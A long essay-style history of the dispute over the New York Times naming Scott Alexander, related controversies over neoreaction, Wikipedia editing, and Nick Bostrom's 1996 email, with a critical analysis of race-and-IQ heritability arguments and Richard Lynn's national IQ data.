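The Times would not promise to leave out Alexander's surname. The Washington Free Beacon reported that he deleted the blog one Monday evening in June and left a single post explaining why. *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes the post. In it, Alexander admitted that he had not always hidden his surname well, but said he had "done better than 'have it get printed in the New York Times'".

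By his count, 513,000 people read the post. Three supporters, including Ben Pace and Rob Bensinger, organized a petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, which asked the editors only to respect his request. According to Lewis-Kraus, more than six thousand people signed within a few days, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Peter Singer and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

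The Times's general policy was to favour printing what it knew. The Desk (2020) quoted Philip Corbett, a Times editor, as saying that the paper weighs fairness and privacy against its main goal, "to tell readers what we know". Metz gave a fuller defence in March 2024 to Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer who signs as ZMD and published the conversation as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz said that Alexander was influential enough to write about, and that when a newspaper writes about such a person it should withhold a fact only for a very good reason, such as real danger. He called Alexander's professional ethics "his issue, not mine", and added that he had found the name in less than five minutes.

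A commenter on the interview pointed out that this was the wrong test, because Metz started with the blog and looked for the name, while a patient would start with the name and might never find the blog. An article in the Times would make the patient's search easy. But a MetaFilter user thought prospective patients had a right to find the blog, because Alexander sometimes wrote lightly disguised anecdotes about people he had treated.

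Some people advised Alexander to persuade the paper that he was in unusual danger. He refused, and later wrote that death threats bothered him about as much as they would anyone and that anonymity "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive". He thought the paper needed a reason to name him, while the paper expected him to justify staying anonymous. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* accuses the Times of inconsistency, because it had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar cases.

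Alexander quit his job to keep his employer out of the dispute, took steps to protect himself, and started Astral Codex Ten under his full name in January 2021. Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, came out on 13 February. It ended with Alexander's decision to publish his name, and one MetaFilter reader was annoyed that it left out what he had given up before doing so.

Alexander believed that the paper wrote a hostile article to punish him for protesting. His evidence was the article's tone and a warning from unnamed people "in the know". Metz told ZMD that he had wanted a conversation from the start and that the deletion had made Alexander's influence "super clear". That would also explain, without a motive of revenge, why the story grew from a piece about the coronavirus into one about power.

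### The sentence about Charles Murray

The essay *The Framers and the Framed* complained that people were arguing over half a dozen separate questions as if they were one. Whether the *Times* should have named Alexander has no bearing on whether it described him accurately, and the dispute about accuracy centred on two sentences.

Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and identified Murray as the writer who had linked race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*. In the next sentence, he cited a different post, in which Alexander noted Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people."

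The first post, linked in the podcast notes *Patrons Only*, dates from May 2016 and is about poverty. Alexander sorted opinions on the subject into quadrants, and Murray was the only public figure he could think of who shared his quadrant. He wrote that neither of them would attribute all class differences to heredity. Both doubted that a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could learn to code, and both wanted the government to guarantee a basic income. The paragraph about Murray does not mention race.

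Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray only on an "unrelated position" and had separately said that Murray's views on race were offensive. He called the implication that he shared those views "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood for a major newspaper".

"Unrelated" is a little too strong. The paragraph is also pessimistic about the trucker's children, and someone can deny that heredity explains all class differences and still think it explains some. Alexander and Murray therefore agreed about something close to the subject of *The Bell Curve*. But they agreed about individuals and social classes, and believing that genes matter there implies nothing about the gap between races, as Lewontin's two plots of seed show. Metz took an agreement about class, described Murray by his views on race, and then added a sentence in which Alexander reports those views without adopting them. Each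 sentence is accurate, but together they lead readers to a conclusion that neither post supports.

When ZMD made a similar objection, Metz answered that what he had written was true and that readers could interpret it in different ways. He said that Alexander and his community often discussed race and IQ, that there was "this dancing around those areas", and that he had done much more reporting than the article contained. These claims are a reason to investigate Alexander's views on race, but they don't justify citing a post about basic income as evidence of those views.

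Alexander also objected to the article's report that he had compared "some feminists" to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He said he had meant a particular group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that by 2017 he had crossed the line out and asked readers to stop quoting it out of context. "Some feminists" was a fair description of what he wrote, but it was unfair to him to omit that he had crossed it out.

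The article also compared an essay by Alexander on women in computing with a memo by James Damore, whom Google fired. Alexander had argued that women mostly lose interest in the field by high school, and he denied that men and women differ in average ability. Metz wrote that Damore blamed the shortage of women in technical jobs on "biological differences, not anything else". This is the plainest factual error among the faults that critics found, because Damore had written, as Reason pointed out, that such differences "may in part explain" the shortage.

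### Neoreaction and Silicon Valley

Metz acknowledged that Alexander had "denounced the neoreactionaries" but wrote that he "also gave them a platform". His example was Nick Land, whose blog was on Slate Star Codex's blogroll, a list of links to other sites. The article called these "the blogs he endorsed". Reason considered this thin evidence, since Land had been known mainly for writing about AI before he became a neoreactionary.

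Metz could have made a better case from Alexander's sympathetic summary of neoreaction and the years in which reactionaries commented on his blog, since both gave them a platform. "Endorsed" is a stronger claim, and a link doesn't establish it, because people also link to blogs they find interesting but disagree with. Alexander replied that he had written a 30,000-word condemnation of one of the right-wing figures in the article, and that the two had since exchanged emails about how unfair it was.

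According to the article, the voices on the blog and its related forums "included white supremacists and neo-fascists". Reason objected that Metz never proved this, but Alexander's own survey of the culture war thread had found a neo-Nazi and a small alt-right minority among its participants. The claim was true of the forums, but without proportions, readers could not tell whether it described a handful of participants or half of them.

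In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) took the article's underlying thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. The journalist Kelsey Piper had discussed that charge with Metz before publication. Metz wrote that she thought discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair, and that she wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told ZMD that she had only suggested ways to find out whether the blog drew people into right-wing extremism, such as looking at its annual reader survey. Metz said he had checked the passage with her and that she objected only after it was published.

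Her suggestion was sensible, but a single survey could have shown only how many readers were on the far right, not whether the blog had changed their views. Finding that out would have required repeated surveys of the same people, including some who had stopped reading.

The article's largest claim was that the blog offered "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche", which mattered because technology companies make decisions that affect millions of people. Some of the links between the blog and Silicon Valley were personal. Alexander said he had met Peter Thiel once, at a party, where they exchanged about two sentences.

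The article's most striking evidence about neoreaction in the technology industry was a set of emails that the investor Balaji Srinivasan and Curtis Yarvin exchanged in 2013 about TechCrunch's article on neoreaction. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) describes Srinivasan as proposing to use the "Dark Enlightenment" to harass "vulnerable" journalists. It faults the Times for burying this story, which did not involve Alexander, by combining it with one about him.

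Srinivasan had also offered Alexander advice about journalists in 2020. Alexander joked that he could not use it "while the Geneva Convention remains in effect". The newsletter column *Weekend reading* cited the joke as an example of how Alexander kept "certain toxic elements close" while claiming to hold them at a distance.

People who run AI companies did read the blog. Altman signed the petition, and Metz later noted that Slate Star Codex appears in OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk. But Alexander wrote a lot about AI, and an executive could take those ideas seriously while ignoring his writing on neoreaction. Metz was still working on the connection in August 2025, when Davis's *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* described a book he was writing about the rationalist ideas that influenced the people who built DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

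Noah Smith objected in *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* that the industry had moved left after a decade of Slate Star Codex. Its leaders had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. The column defending Metz answered that investors such as Thiel and Marc Andreessen seldom explained their politics, so reporters looked for clues in what people around them read. That explains reporters' interest in the blog, but a blog is poor evidence of what its silent readers believe. Smith's evidence is also out of date, because several technology executives courted Trump in 2024 and 2025. That change doesn't show that they got their politics from Alexander, who voted for Joe Biden in 2020.

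### The 2014 email

Later in February 2021, Topher Brennan, an online acquaintance of Alexander's, posted screenshots of an email Alexander had sent him on 20 February 2014. Brennan thought Alexander was being dishonest about his relationship to neoreaction, according to *The Scott Alexander Email*, a critical line-by-line commentary by segyges. Brennan later deleted the screenshots but told *Weekend reading* that they were "100% real". When *Weekend reading* asked Alexander whether he disputed the email, he said he would rather not contribute to more articles about himself. Asked if he had said anything about it, he answered "No." He later turned down another critic's invitation to comment on its authenticity.

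Alexander wrote the email four months after his rebuttal of neoreaction, to convince Brennan that he wasn't wasting his time on neoreactionaries. The first of his eight points begins: "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct." He linked to a long post arguing that the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans is largely heritable, and to Steve Sailer's account of a survey of intelligence researchers. He asked Brennan never to tell anyone, and said that if Brennan did, he would probably leave the internet forever or seek "some sort of horrible revenge".

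He also called neoreactionary writing "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold". He wanted to spread the good parts, which included criticism of social justice. He hoped reactionaries would drop their talk of monarchy, feudalism, traditional gender roles and the Cathedral, and he thought his criticism was already having some effect. He wrote that becoming a reactionary himself would be "stupid" and would make it harder to reach other readers. He also mentioned two less noble motives, which were that posts about neoreaction or gender brought his blog about five times as many visits as anything else and that he enjoyed having some reactionaries as commenters.

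segyges argues that the email settles the question of what Alexander believed. HBD comes first in the list, and the links show that Alexander meant race and intelligence. The plea for secrecy shows that he was hiding this from the public. In this reading, he wrote rebuttals of neoreaction partly to advertise it, and he did suggest in the email that his FAQ might have inspired some of the recent press interest.

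A defender in the LessWrong discussion *Human biodiversity part 4 Astral Codex Ten* thinks critics ignore the garbage and treat the few nuggets as support for everything neoreactionaries believed. Defenders can also point to the email's wording. Alexander wrote that he was making "the strongest argument I can", so he may have overstated his case to win over a sceptical acquaintance. He probably did so when he told Brennan that crime had risen tenfold in a century, since his own FAQ had explained why such figures mislead. The threat of revenge also reads like a joke.

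The critics are right about hereditarianism, at least as of early 2014. "Probably partially correct", next to a link about the Black-white gap, is a hedged statement of the hereditarian claim, and the joke about revenge doesn't change that. Alexander also clearly kept the opinion out of his public writing. The email doesn't justify Metz's sentence about Murray, which was published before the email became public and relied on a post about something else. But it makes Alexander's indignant reply look incomplete, because he attacked the newspaper's inference without telling readers what he had privately thought about the claim.

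The critics read too much into the email's comments on neoreaction. Alexander rejected monarchy in private as he had in public, and he wanted the movement to give up most of its programme. segyges also makes some far-fetched inferences. For example, Alexander mentioned Yarvin's theory that modern poetry is bad because universities expanded. segyges concedes that the remark is ambiguous, but offers as "one obvious explanation" that Alexander blamed the admission of Black students. Alexander doesn't say this in the email. The email is also from 2014, so it doesn't establish what he thought years later. His public writing on national IQ is better evidence of that.

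The dispute over whether it was ethical to publish the email resembles the one over Alexander's surname. segyges thinks Brennan owed Alexander no secrecy, because Alexander asked for it only after making the disclosure. Alexander's defenders could answer that people often say risky things to acquaintances and rely on their discretion. Whether or not Brennan should have published the email, readers who now know about it have no good reason to ignore it.

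### How Wikipedia described LessWrong

Wikipedia's editors have to cite published sources that the site considers reliable, so an article in the Times can outweigh anything the people in it write on their own blogs. In 2024 TracingWoodgrains, the former participant in the culture war thread, published *Reliable Sources*, an investigation of how one editor, David Gerard, had used this rule. TracingWoodgrains said at the outset that he was "not a disinterested observer". He had many rationalist friends, and he wrote the essay after Gerard boasted of helping with a critical newspaper article about a conference that TracingWoodgrains had attended.

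Gerard became a Wikipedia administrator in 2004 and has made more than 200,000 edits. He joined LessWrong in 2010, wrote over three thousand comments there, and for a while recommended the site to others. He disliked its discussions of race and IQ and stopped going to meetups after somebody raised the subject at one. By early 2014 he found much of the site "utterly offputting and repellent". He was also a leading editor of RationalWiki, where he worked on the article about neoreaction and added Michael Anissimov's former job at Yudkowsky's institute as a link between neoreactionaries and rationalists.

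Anissimov gave TracingWoodgrains his account of that link. He said he began volunteering for the institute around 2002 and reading Yarvin around 2008, but hid his politics from his colleagues because he expected them to reject him. He spoke openly only after the institute let him go in 2012, and found rationalists uninterested. Anissimov has reasons to tell the story this way, but his account fits the timing of his blog, More Right.

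Wikipedia's article about LessWrong at first mentioned neoreaction in a single sentence. By his own account, Gerard spent about six months in 2016 helping his old friend Elizabeth Sandifer research, edit and publicize *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. Adam Riggio, a friend of Sandifer's, then wrote an essay about the book. Gerard cited the essay on Wikipedia as a source for the connection between LessWrong and neoreaction, so an idea he had helped develop could now enter the encyclopedia under someone else's name.

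He also cited Breitbart's guide to the alt-right and an article in the German newspaper FAZ. A LessWrong member had predicted that Wikipedia would cite the Breitbart guide. TracingWoodgrains suspects that both pieces took the claim from pages Gerard had edited, but this is a guess. One of Breitbart's writers could not remember the context, and FAZ no longer had the notes.

Neoreactionaries did argue on LessWrong, so the dispute was mainly about proportion. Gerard had once added a survey showing that fewer than 2% of members identified as neoreactionary. When he later gave neoreaction its own section, he deleted the survey. This is the most damaging edit TracingWoodgrains describes, because the figure let readers judge how much the section mattered. Another editor removed the section in 2019, arguing that its sources had got the claim from Wikipedia or RationalWiki. Gerard called this editor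 a conspiracy theorist, and the section stayed.

Gerard began editing Alexander's Wikipedia page the day after Alexander deleted his blog, and quickly became its most active editor. He repeatedly added an obscure academic paper that Alexander had published under his full name, at a time when Wikipedia's policy favoured leaving the name out. When the Times article appeared, Gerard wrote elsewhere that he had sent Metz "SO MUCH material" and had encouraged him to use the name. He then dismissed a list of published criticisms of the article because none came from a source he considered reliable.

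Gerard's boast may exaggerate his influence. Metz found the name by himself and says he did a great deal of reporting. Metz had also written critically about Gerard's conduct on Wikipedia, so the two were not old allies.

Wikipedia warns editors against editing the biographies of people with whom they have a serious dispute. When others accused Gerard of a conflict of interest, he called the charge bizarre and asked for evidence from his edits. One ally argued that sanctions should prevent harm rather than punish it. In an earlier dispute over effective altruism, Gerard had rejected the idea that critics and members were equally biased, because he thought members were promoting a fringe movement and he was not. His argument has some merit, since a community's members also have an interest in how Wikipedia describes them, but it doesn't cover an editor who helps to produce the coverage and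 then decides which replies to it count. Wikipedia's editors voted to ban him from writing about Alexander.

Gerard declined to comment for TracingWoodgrains's essay, saying he could not see it as a "productive use of my time". His Wikipedia edits are public and support much of the essay's case, though its portrait of him as a "vindictive ex" is an interpretation of his motives. His ban covered only edits about Alexander. Wikipedia's article about LessWrong still included the section on neoreaction when the essay appeared in 2024.

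## Race and IQ, from the Bostrom email to national IQ estimates, 2023–2025

Two years after Alexander's 2014 email on hereditarianism became public, an email Nick Bostrom wrote in 1996 divided the effective altruists. He had sent it, as a student in London, to the Extropians, a mailing list where transhumanists discussed science fiction and future technology. By 2023 he was a philosophy professor at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute. His book *Superintelligence* had brought the case for worrying about advanced AI to a wide audience.

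Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, with a statement titled *Apology for an Old Email*. He said that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, and that he wanted to release the worst of his own before anyone could use it in a smear campaign.

### What Bostrom apologized for

The Extropians had been discussing offensive ways of speaking on their email list. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes Bostrom's contribution at length. He wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of talking, and gave as an example the sentence that black people are more stupid than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, though he might be wrong about the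 facts, and that he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. But he said most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he paraphrased with a racial slur. He concluded that such bluntness might be admirable on the list but would work badly with outsiders and could damage the speaker.

In 2023 Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and said that it did not represent his views, then or now. He had apologized within a day of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes produced gaps in cognitive capacity. He said he lacked the expertise to judge whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, and would leave that debate to people "who have more relevant knowledge". He rejected eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured giving parents wide choice over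 genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement.

Readers could not tell how much of the email Bostrom had retracted in his apology. The email contained a slur, a defence of giving offence and a factual claim about average IQ. He clearly rejected the slur and the style, but did not say whether he still believed the factual claim. He also raised the question of whether genes contribute to group differences, which the passages printed in Cherwell do not mention, and declined to answer it. A philosopher who hasn't studied the genetics can reasonably decline, but because this was an apology for a racist email, many readers took the refusal as a hint that he thought genes did contribute.

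### The split on the EA Forum

Within three days, the Centre for Effective Altruism responded with a one-paragraph statement, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023). It began with the principle that "all people count equally" and condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words".

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to almost all of the statement. It linked to neither the email nor the apology, so readers could not tell which of them the centre was condemning, and Habryka found the apology quite reasonable. He also denied that effective altruists were committed to counting everyone equally. He thought they weigh people about equally because human minds seem to differ little in the ways that matter morally. He wrote that the movement would face a real dilemma if populations did differ a lot in those ways, but that any such variation was probably small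 and almost certainly did not match historical racism.

Amber Dawn, another forum member, answered that the principle means only that one person's wellbeing matters no more than another's. A health service can favour young patients because they stand to lose more years, and still value each year equally. Habryka's comment scored 177 on the forum and Amber Dawn's reply scored 187.

Habryka's argument makes sense for comparisons between people and fish, or between people and digital minds, which he also discussed. In a dispute about race, it made equal treatment seem to depend on a scientific result. Equal treatment doesn't have to depend on one, even by his own reasoning, because a test score does not measure how much a person can suffer or enjoy life.

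On 20 January Hashim apologized for the wording. He had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists and had meant to condemn the 1996 email. He thought the centre had been right to say something but wished he had written the paragraph more carefully.

Other members argued about Bostrom's apology itself. Banu (2023), in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, called it defensive and cowardly because Bostrom stressed the email's age, the behaviour of others on the list and his fear of a smear. She also thought the claim about intelligence was wrong, and that anyone who made it should know its history, which includes about 60,000 sterilizations under American eugenics programmes. A commenter who identified as black and Nigerian disagreed, and thought slightly better of Bostrom after the affair because he had refused to profess a more acceptable view than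 the one he held. Someone else asked whether one man's "sense of epistemic integrity" was worth the hurt to black members and the damage to work against malaria.

One participant in that exchange compared Bostrom to an atheist who wants to help women in rural Afghanistan and would do better to pass as a Muslim. The comparison shows that honesty can have bad consequences. But if effective altruists adopted a policy of hiding their beliefs in this way, outsiders would have good reason to distrust them when they denied holding hereditarian views.

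In *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, titotal argued that an apology should be judged by whether it acknowledges the offence, expresses remorse and offers amends, not by the accuracy of its science. In titotal's view, a digression on eugenics does none of these things. The member who first posted the apology in *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* thought the passage about genetics sounded like a dog whistle. In *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology*, one side feared that punishing people who break taboos would drive away the kind of person who had built effective altruism. One reply cited William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, who had popularized counterintuitive ethics by fitting them to his listeners' intuitions. Bostrom's defenders were mostly decouplers, who asked whether each sentence was accurate, while his critics asked what he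 was doing by including it in an apology.

### Oxford's inquiry

Students at Bostrom's university objected to the email. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a black student who took philosophy, told Cherwell she was terrified that someone who could have taught her would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent. Joyce Ekakoro, another student, said the email had left her "upset and uneasy". The Faculty of Philosophy said it did not moderate its members' opinions but rejected both Bostrom's views and his language.

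Oxford University investigated, and in August 2023 it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to an extract he chose and added to his statement. The extract addresses his character but not the claim about IQ. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Someone whom reviewers had consulted about the institute's place in Oxford said that its relations with the university had broken down before the email came to light, so the email may have had little to do with the closure.

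### What heritability measures

Bostrom left the question of genes to the experts, whose arguments usually begin with heritability. In its most common form, this is the share of the variation in a trait that goes with the additive effects of genes:

h² = V(A) / V(P)

V(P) is the total variance of the trait in a population, and V(A) is the part due to those genetic effects. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024), the term dates from the 1930s and helped breeders predict how far milk yield or seed production would respond to selection. A heritability of 0.5 for IQ means that genetic differences account for half of the variance in scores among the people studied, in the conditions they live in, not that half of a person's intelligence comes from genes. If a country gave all its children equally good schools, schooling would cause less of the variation and heritability would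 rise, even though nobody's genes had changed.

*The IQ Hereditarian Ship Is Sinking* (Joseph, 2026) reports that standard psychology textbooks put the heritability of intelligence at about 60%, or between 50% and 80%. Joseph does not accept that IQ differences are mainly hereditary. He also mentions critics who question the racial gap in scores itself, on the grounds that test designers choose questions on which men and women score about equally but let racial differences remain.

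The modern dispute began in 1969, when the psychologist Arthur Jensen estimated the heritability of IQ at about 80% and called it a "not unreasonable hypothesis" that genes were strongly involved in the gap of about 15 points between black and white Americans. According to Feldman's *Echoes of the Past* (2014), Jensen inferred that educational programmes in lower-scoring communities could not succeed. But Jensen (1972) conceded that high heritability within two groups "does not by itself prove" that the difference between them is partly genetic. Lewontin made the same point in reply to Jensen, using the example of two plots of seed.

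### From within groups to between them

In the 1970s the behaviour geneticist John DeFries argued that Lewontin had chosen an extreme case. DeFries offered a formula for the others, which for large groups is:

h²(between) = h²(within) × r(1 − t) / [t(1 − r)]

Here t is the share of the variance in the trait that lies between the groups, and r is the share of the genetic variance that does. Researchers can calculate t from test scores. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages one standard deviation apart, which is 15 IQ points. Each average is half a standard deviation from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is 0.5², or 0.25, compared with 1 within them. Then t is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. If heritability within each group is 0.5, everything else depends on r:

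| r | Heritability between groups | Size of the genetic gap, out of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 15 |

Lewontin's seed example matches the first row, because both plots came from the same bag. People assume the fourth row when they apply the heritability for individuals directly to groups, because the two heritabilities are equal only if r equals t.

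*Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups* (Schraiber and Edge, 2024) explains why nobody can estimate r for human intelligence. To measure it, researchers would have to separate the effects of the groups' genes from those of their environments, which is the problem the formula was supposed to solve. Plant scientists can grow two varieties in the same field, but nobody can raise large random samples of two human populations in identical conditions, including how other people treat them.

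Even the correct value of r would leave the direction of the genetic difference open. Schraiber and Edge show that for two groups the heritability of the gap is:

h²(between) = G² / (G + E)²

G is the genetic difference between the averages and E is the environmental one. The formula squares G, so its sign disappears. In the third row of the table, the higher-scoring group could have a genetic advantage of 7 points and an environmental advantage of 8, or a genetic disadvantage of 7 and an environmental advantage of 22. Squaring also means that a heritability of 0.22 implies a genetic gap of almost half the total, and that the result can exceed 1 when the environment offsets part of a genetic difference.

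A common egalitarian argument, based on Lewontin's finding that most human genetic diversity lies within populations rather than between them, also fails here. *Diversity and its causes* (2022) defends his use of this finding against racial classification. The finding suggests that r is small for a typical gene, but the table shows that an r of only 0.1 would be enough for a genetic gap of several points. Some hereditarians instead estimate r from the average genetic distance between populations, as if intelligence had drifted at random. Drift has no preferred direction, so this method could not show which group had gained. Natural selection could also have made the difference smaller or larger than drift would.

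### Hereditarian arguments and the replies

Fuerst and Warne answered Schraiber and Edge on behalf of the hereditarians in *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*. They agree that heritability within groups does not by itself determine the cause of a gap, but argue that it becomes informative under a "common causation assumption", that whatever makes groups differ also makes individuals within the groups differ. Heritability between groups then rises in proportion to heritability within them. The journal that had published Schraiber and Edge declined the reply on the ground that it added little to the discussion. Fuerst and Warne's algebra is right, but the slope of that relationship depends on r, which their assumption does not supply.

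Another hereditarian argument depends more heavily on the assumption. If heritability is 0.5, the environment accounts for half the variance within each group. For the environment alone to produce a gap of one standard deviation, the two groups' average environments would have to be 1/√0.5, or about 1.4, standard deviations apart. With Jensen's heritability figure of 0.8, they would have to be about 2.2 standard deviations apart. Hereditarians think black and white Americans' circumstances do not differ that much.

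This calculation leaves out any influence that affects nearly everyone in one group and hardly anyone in the other, since such an influence adds little to the variation within either. Hereditarians call these influences "X-factors" and ask critics to name one. The Flynn effect, a rise in average scores of about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, is a similar case. People born fifty years apart could differ by a full standard deviation with almost the same genes, yet heritability estimates within each generation did not reflect the rise. Some hereditarians answer that the gains came largely from familiarity with abstract puzzles and not from general intelligence. If they are right, test scores can be misleading when people have had different schooling, which is also a problem for comparisons between groups.

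*Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences* (2007) uses twins to estimate how heritable success is on individual puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test, then looks at whether the more heritable puzzles also show larger differences between groups. Hereditarians regard such a match as a sign that the same genes are behind both individual and group differences. But puzzles that better separate strong solvers from weak ones will tend to show both higher heritability and larger group differences, even if bad schools caused all of the difference between groups.

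Hereditarians also study people of mixed ancestry. They argue that if African Americans with more European ancestry score higher on average, genes are the likely reason. Schraiber and Edge object that ancestry can be correlated with environment. People with more European ancestry may have lighter skin and meet less discrimination, or come from families that gained property and education earlier. Adjusting for parents' income accounts for only some of these environmental differences.

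The newest evidence comes from polygenic scores. Researchers compare the DNA of very large numbers of people and give each genetic variant a weight, β, according to how strongly it goes with test scores or years of schooling. A person's polygenic score adds up the weights:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a variant that the person carries. The scores predict a modest part of the differences among people with ancestry similar to that of the original study's participants. Hereditarians have also used the scores to compare the averages of different populations, a practice geneticists widely regard as unsound. Most of the weights come from people of European descent, and the scores predict much less well in people of African descent. One reason is that a variant in the score often has no effect itself but tends to be inherited along with one that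 does, and the link between the two differs between populations.

The weights also pick up differences in environment. If a variant is more common in a region with good schools, it will seem to raise test scores. The error for any single variant may be tiny, but thousands of them can add up in the same direction. In 2019 teams led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail found that this had happened with height. Northern Europeans had appeared to have a large genetic advantage in height over southern Europeans, but most of the evidence that natural selection had caused this disappeared when the researchers took their weights from a more uniform British sample. Comparing the intelligence of Africans and Europeans is much harder, because intelligence is harder to measure than height and the two populations differ more than northern and southern Europeans do.

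Some hereditarians appeal to surveys in which intelligence researchers attributed part of the black–white IQ gap to genes. Only a minority of those invited responded, so the surveys are a poor guide to expert opinion. In a 2014 book, the journalist Nicholas Wade argued that recent evolution helped to explain differences between societies. Feldman recounts that 143 scientists signed a letter criticizing the book.

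Nobody has shown that genes contribute to the IQ gap between black and white Americans, and the usual argument from heritability does not support the claim. Nor has anyone shown that the genetic difference is exactly zero, and if there is one, its direction is unknown. Yarvin was wrong to assert in 2008 that the answer had been obvious for thirty years. Alexander's private opinion in 2014 that hereditarianism was "probably partially correct" was more cautious but still went further than the evidence.

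### Richard Lynn's samples

In comparisons between countries, the test scores themselves are also a problem. The British psychologist Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published estimates of national IQ in 2002, and Lynn and others revised them for years. Lynn called himself a "scientific racist", and Ulster University withdrew his emeritus title after students protested. He died in 2023.

Few countries have tested a representative sample of their people, so Lynn collected whatever studies he could find. In 2010 he and the Dutch methodologist Jelte Wicherts disagreed in print about the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa, which Lynn put near 70 and Wicherts near 80. Carl (2025) defends Lynn in *Are Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates flawed?* and describes the dispute over which studies to count. Wicherts suspected that Lynn had excluded some studies because their averages were high. Lynn replied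 that those samples came from elite groups, such as private-school pupils.

Wicherts's figure also depended on which children he excluded. In *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Hive Mind"*, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander quotes a passage that puts Wicherts's average at about 82. The passage attributes the twelve-point gap between this figure and Lynn's partly to Wicherts's exclusion of pupils from poor families with nutrition problems. Excluding them makes sense for estimating how healthy African children score, but it overstates the average wherever many children are malnourished.

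In the spreadsheet behind a later version of the estimates, McLaughlin found that the compilers had raised every result below 60 to exactly 60, changing the results of 43 studies (*Bad Science, Good Politics*). All eight studies from Nepal had originally come out between 40.7 and 48.3. A result of 41 for ordinary Nepalis should have made the compilers doubt the tests, and raising it to 60 only hid the problem. Thailand's studies ranged from 60 to 110, and the 57 from the United States ranged from 70.5 to 109.9. Some spread is normal when samples are small and come from different communities, but Thailand's 50-point range is larger than the gap between Malawi and Singapore in one of Lynn's papers, so a national average can depend heavily on which studies are chosen.

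The estimates still have supporters. Cremieux argues in *National IQs Are Valid* that Lynn's results are meaningful and that later data have replicated them. Wicherts told Retraction Watch, in *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database* (2025), that Lynn's successor, David Becker, had fixed some problems but that many of the basic ones remained. He advised researchers not to use the data until someone had rigorously validated them.

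### What journals and societies did

Journals were slow to act on Richard Lynn's work. Samorodnitsky, Bird and colleagues recount in *Journals that published Richard Lynn's racist 'research' articles should retract them* (2024) that an Elsevier journal devoted a special issue to his work in 2012, and that its contributors gave him a ceremonial sword at a dinner in London. In 2019 the journal Psych attached an *Expression of Concern* to Lynn's reflections on his decades of research on race and intelligence. In 2020 the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use the national IQ data.

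In 2024 the Royal Society's journal Proceedings B retracted a 2010 paper by Christopher Eppig and colleagues. The paper argued that national IQ was low where infectious disease was common, because a child's body has to divide its energy between fighting parasites and building a brain. Hereditarians had reason to dislike this environmental explanation. According to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024), the authors admitted some flaws in Lynn's data but stood by their conclusion. The editors cited inaccuracies and biases in the data, and also the harm of using figures that made whole regions appear to be below normal intelligence. Bad data are enough reason to retract a paper, and by also citing harm, the editors made it easier for Lynn's supporters to call the decision political.

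Two other researchers, Christopher Hassall and Tom Sherratt, had used the same data in a 2011 paper to illustrate a statistical method. After the retraction, they said they would ask their journal to look at the paper again, and Sherratt wanted a "public health warning" on the data. But Hassall pointed out that the results were much the same with scores from PISA, an international school test with better samples.

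Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, has campaigned for retractions. By November 2025 she had listed 174 studies that used the data and written to 18 journals, according to Retraction Watch. Only two papers had been retracted, the one by Eppig's group and a 2023 paper on the "electromagnetic foundations" of gender inequality. Sear said most editors ignored or dismissed her. One researcher on her list, who asked for anonymity, had used the figures to study economic growth without knowing how controversial they were. Elsevier began reviewing its own papers in December 2024 and said a year later that the work was nearly complete.

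That November, a US appeals court dismissed an appeal by Bryan Pesta, a hereditarian psychologist who co-wrote one of the papers on Sear's list. Cleveland State University had fired him over his use of genetic data from the National Institutes of Health. Pesta said the university had violated his academic freedom. The court found that, regardless of the controversy over his conclusions, officials had reason to be alarmed by how he handled sensitive data and what he told the institutes about his research.

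### Alexander's defence of Lynn's numbers

In January 2025, Alexander published *How To Stop Worrying And Learn To Love Lynn's National IQ Estimates* on Astral Codex Ten. He wanted to answer two worries about figures such as Lynn's average of 60 for Malawi, that they were racist and that they were absurd.

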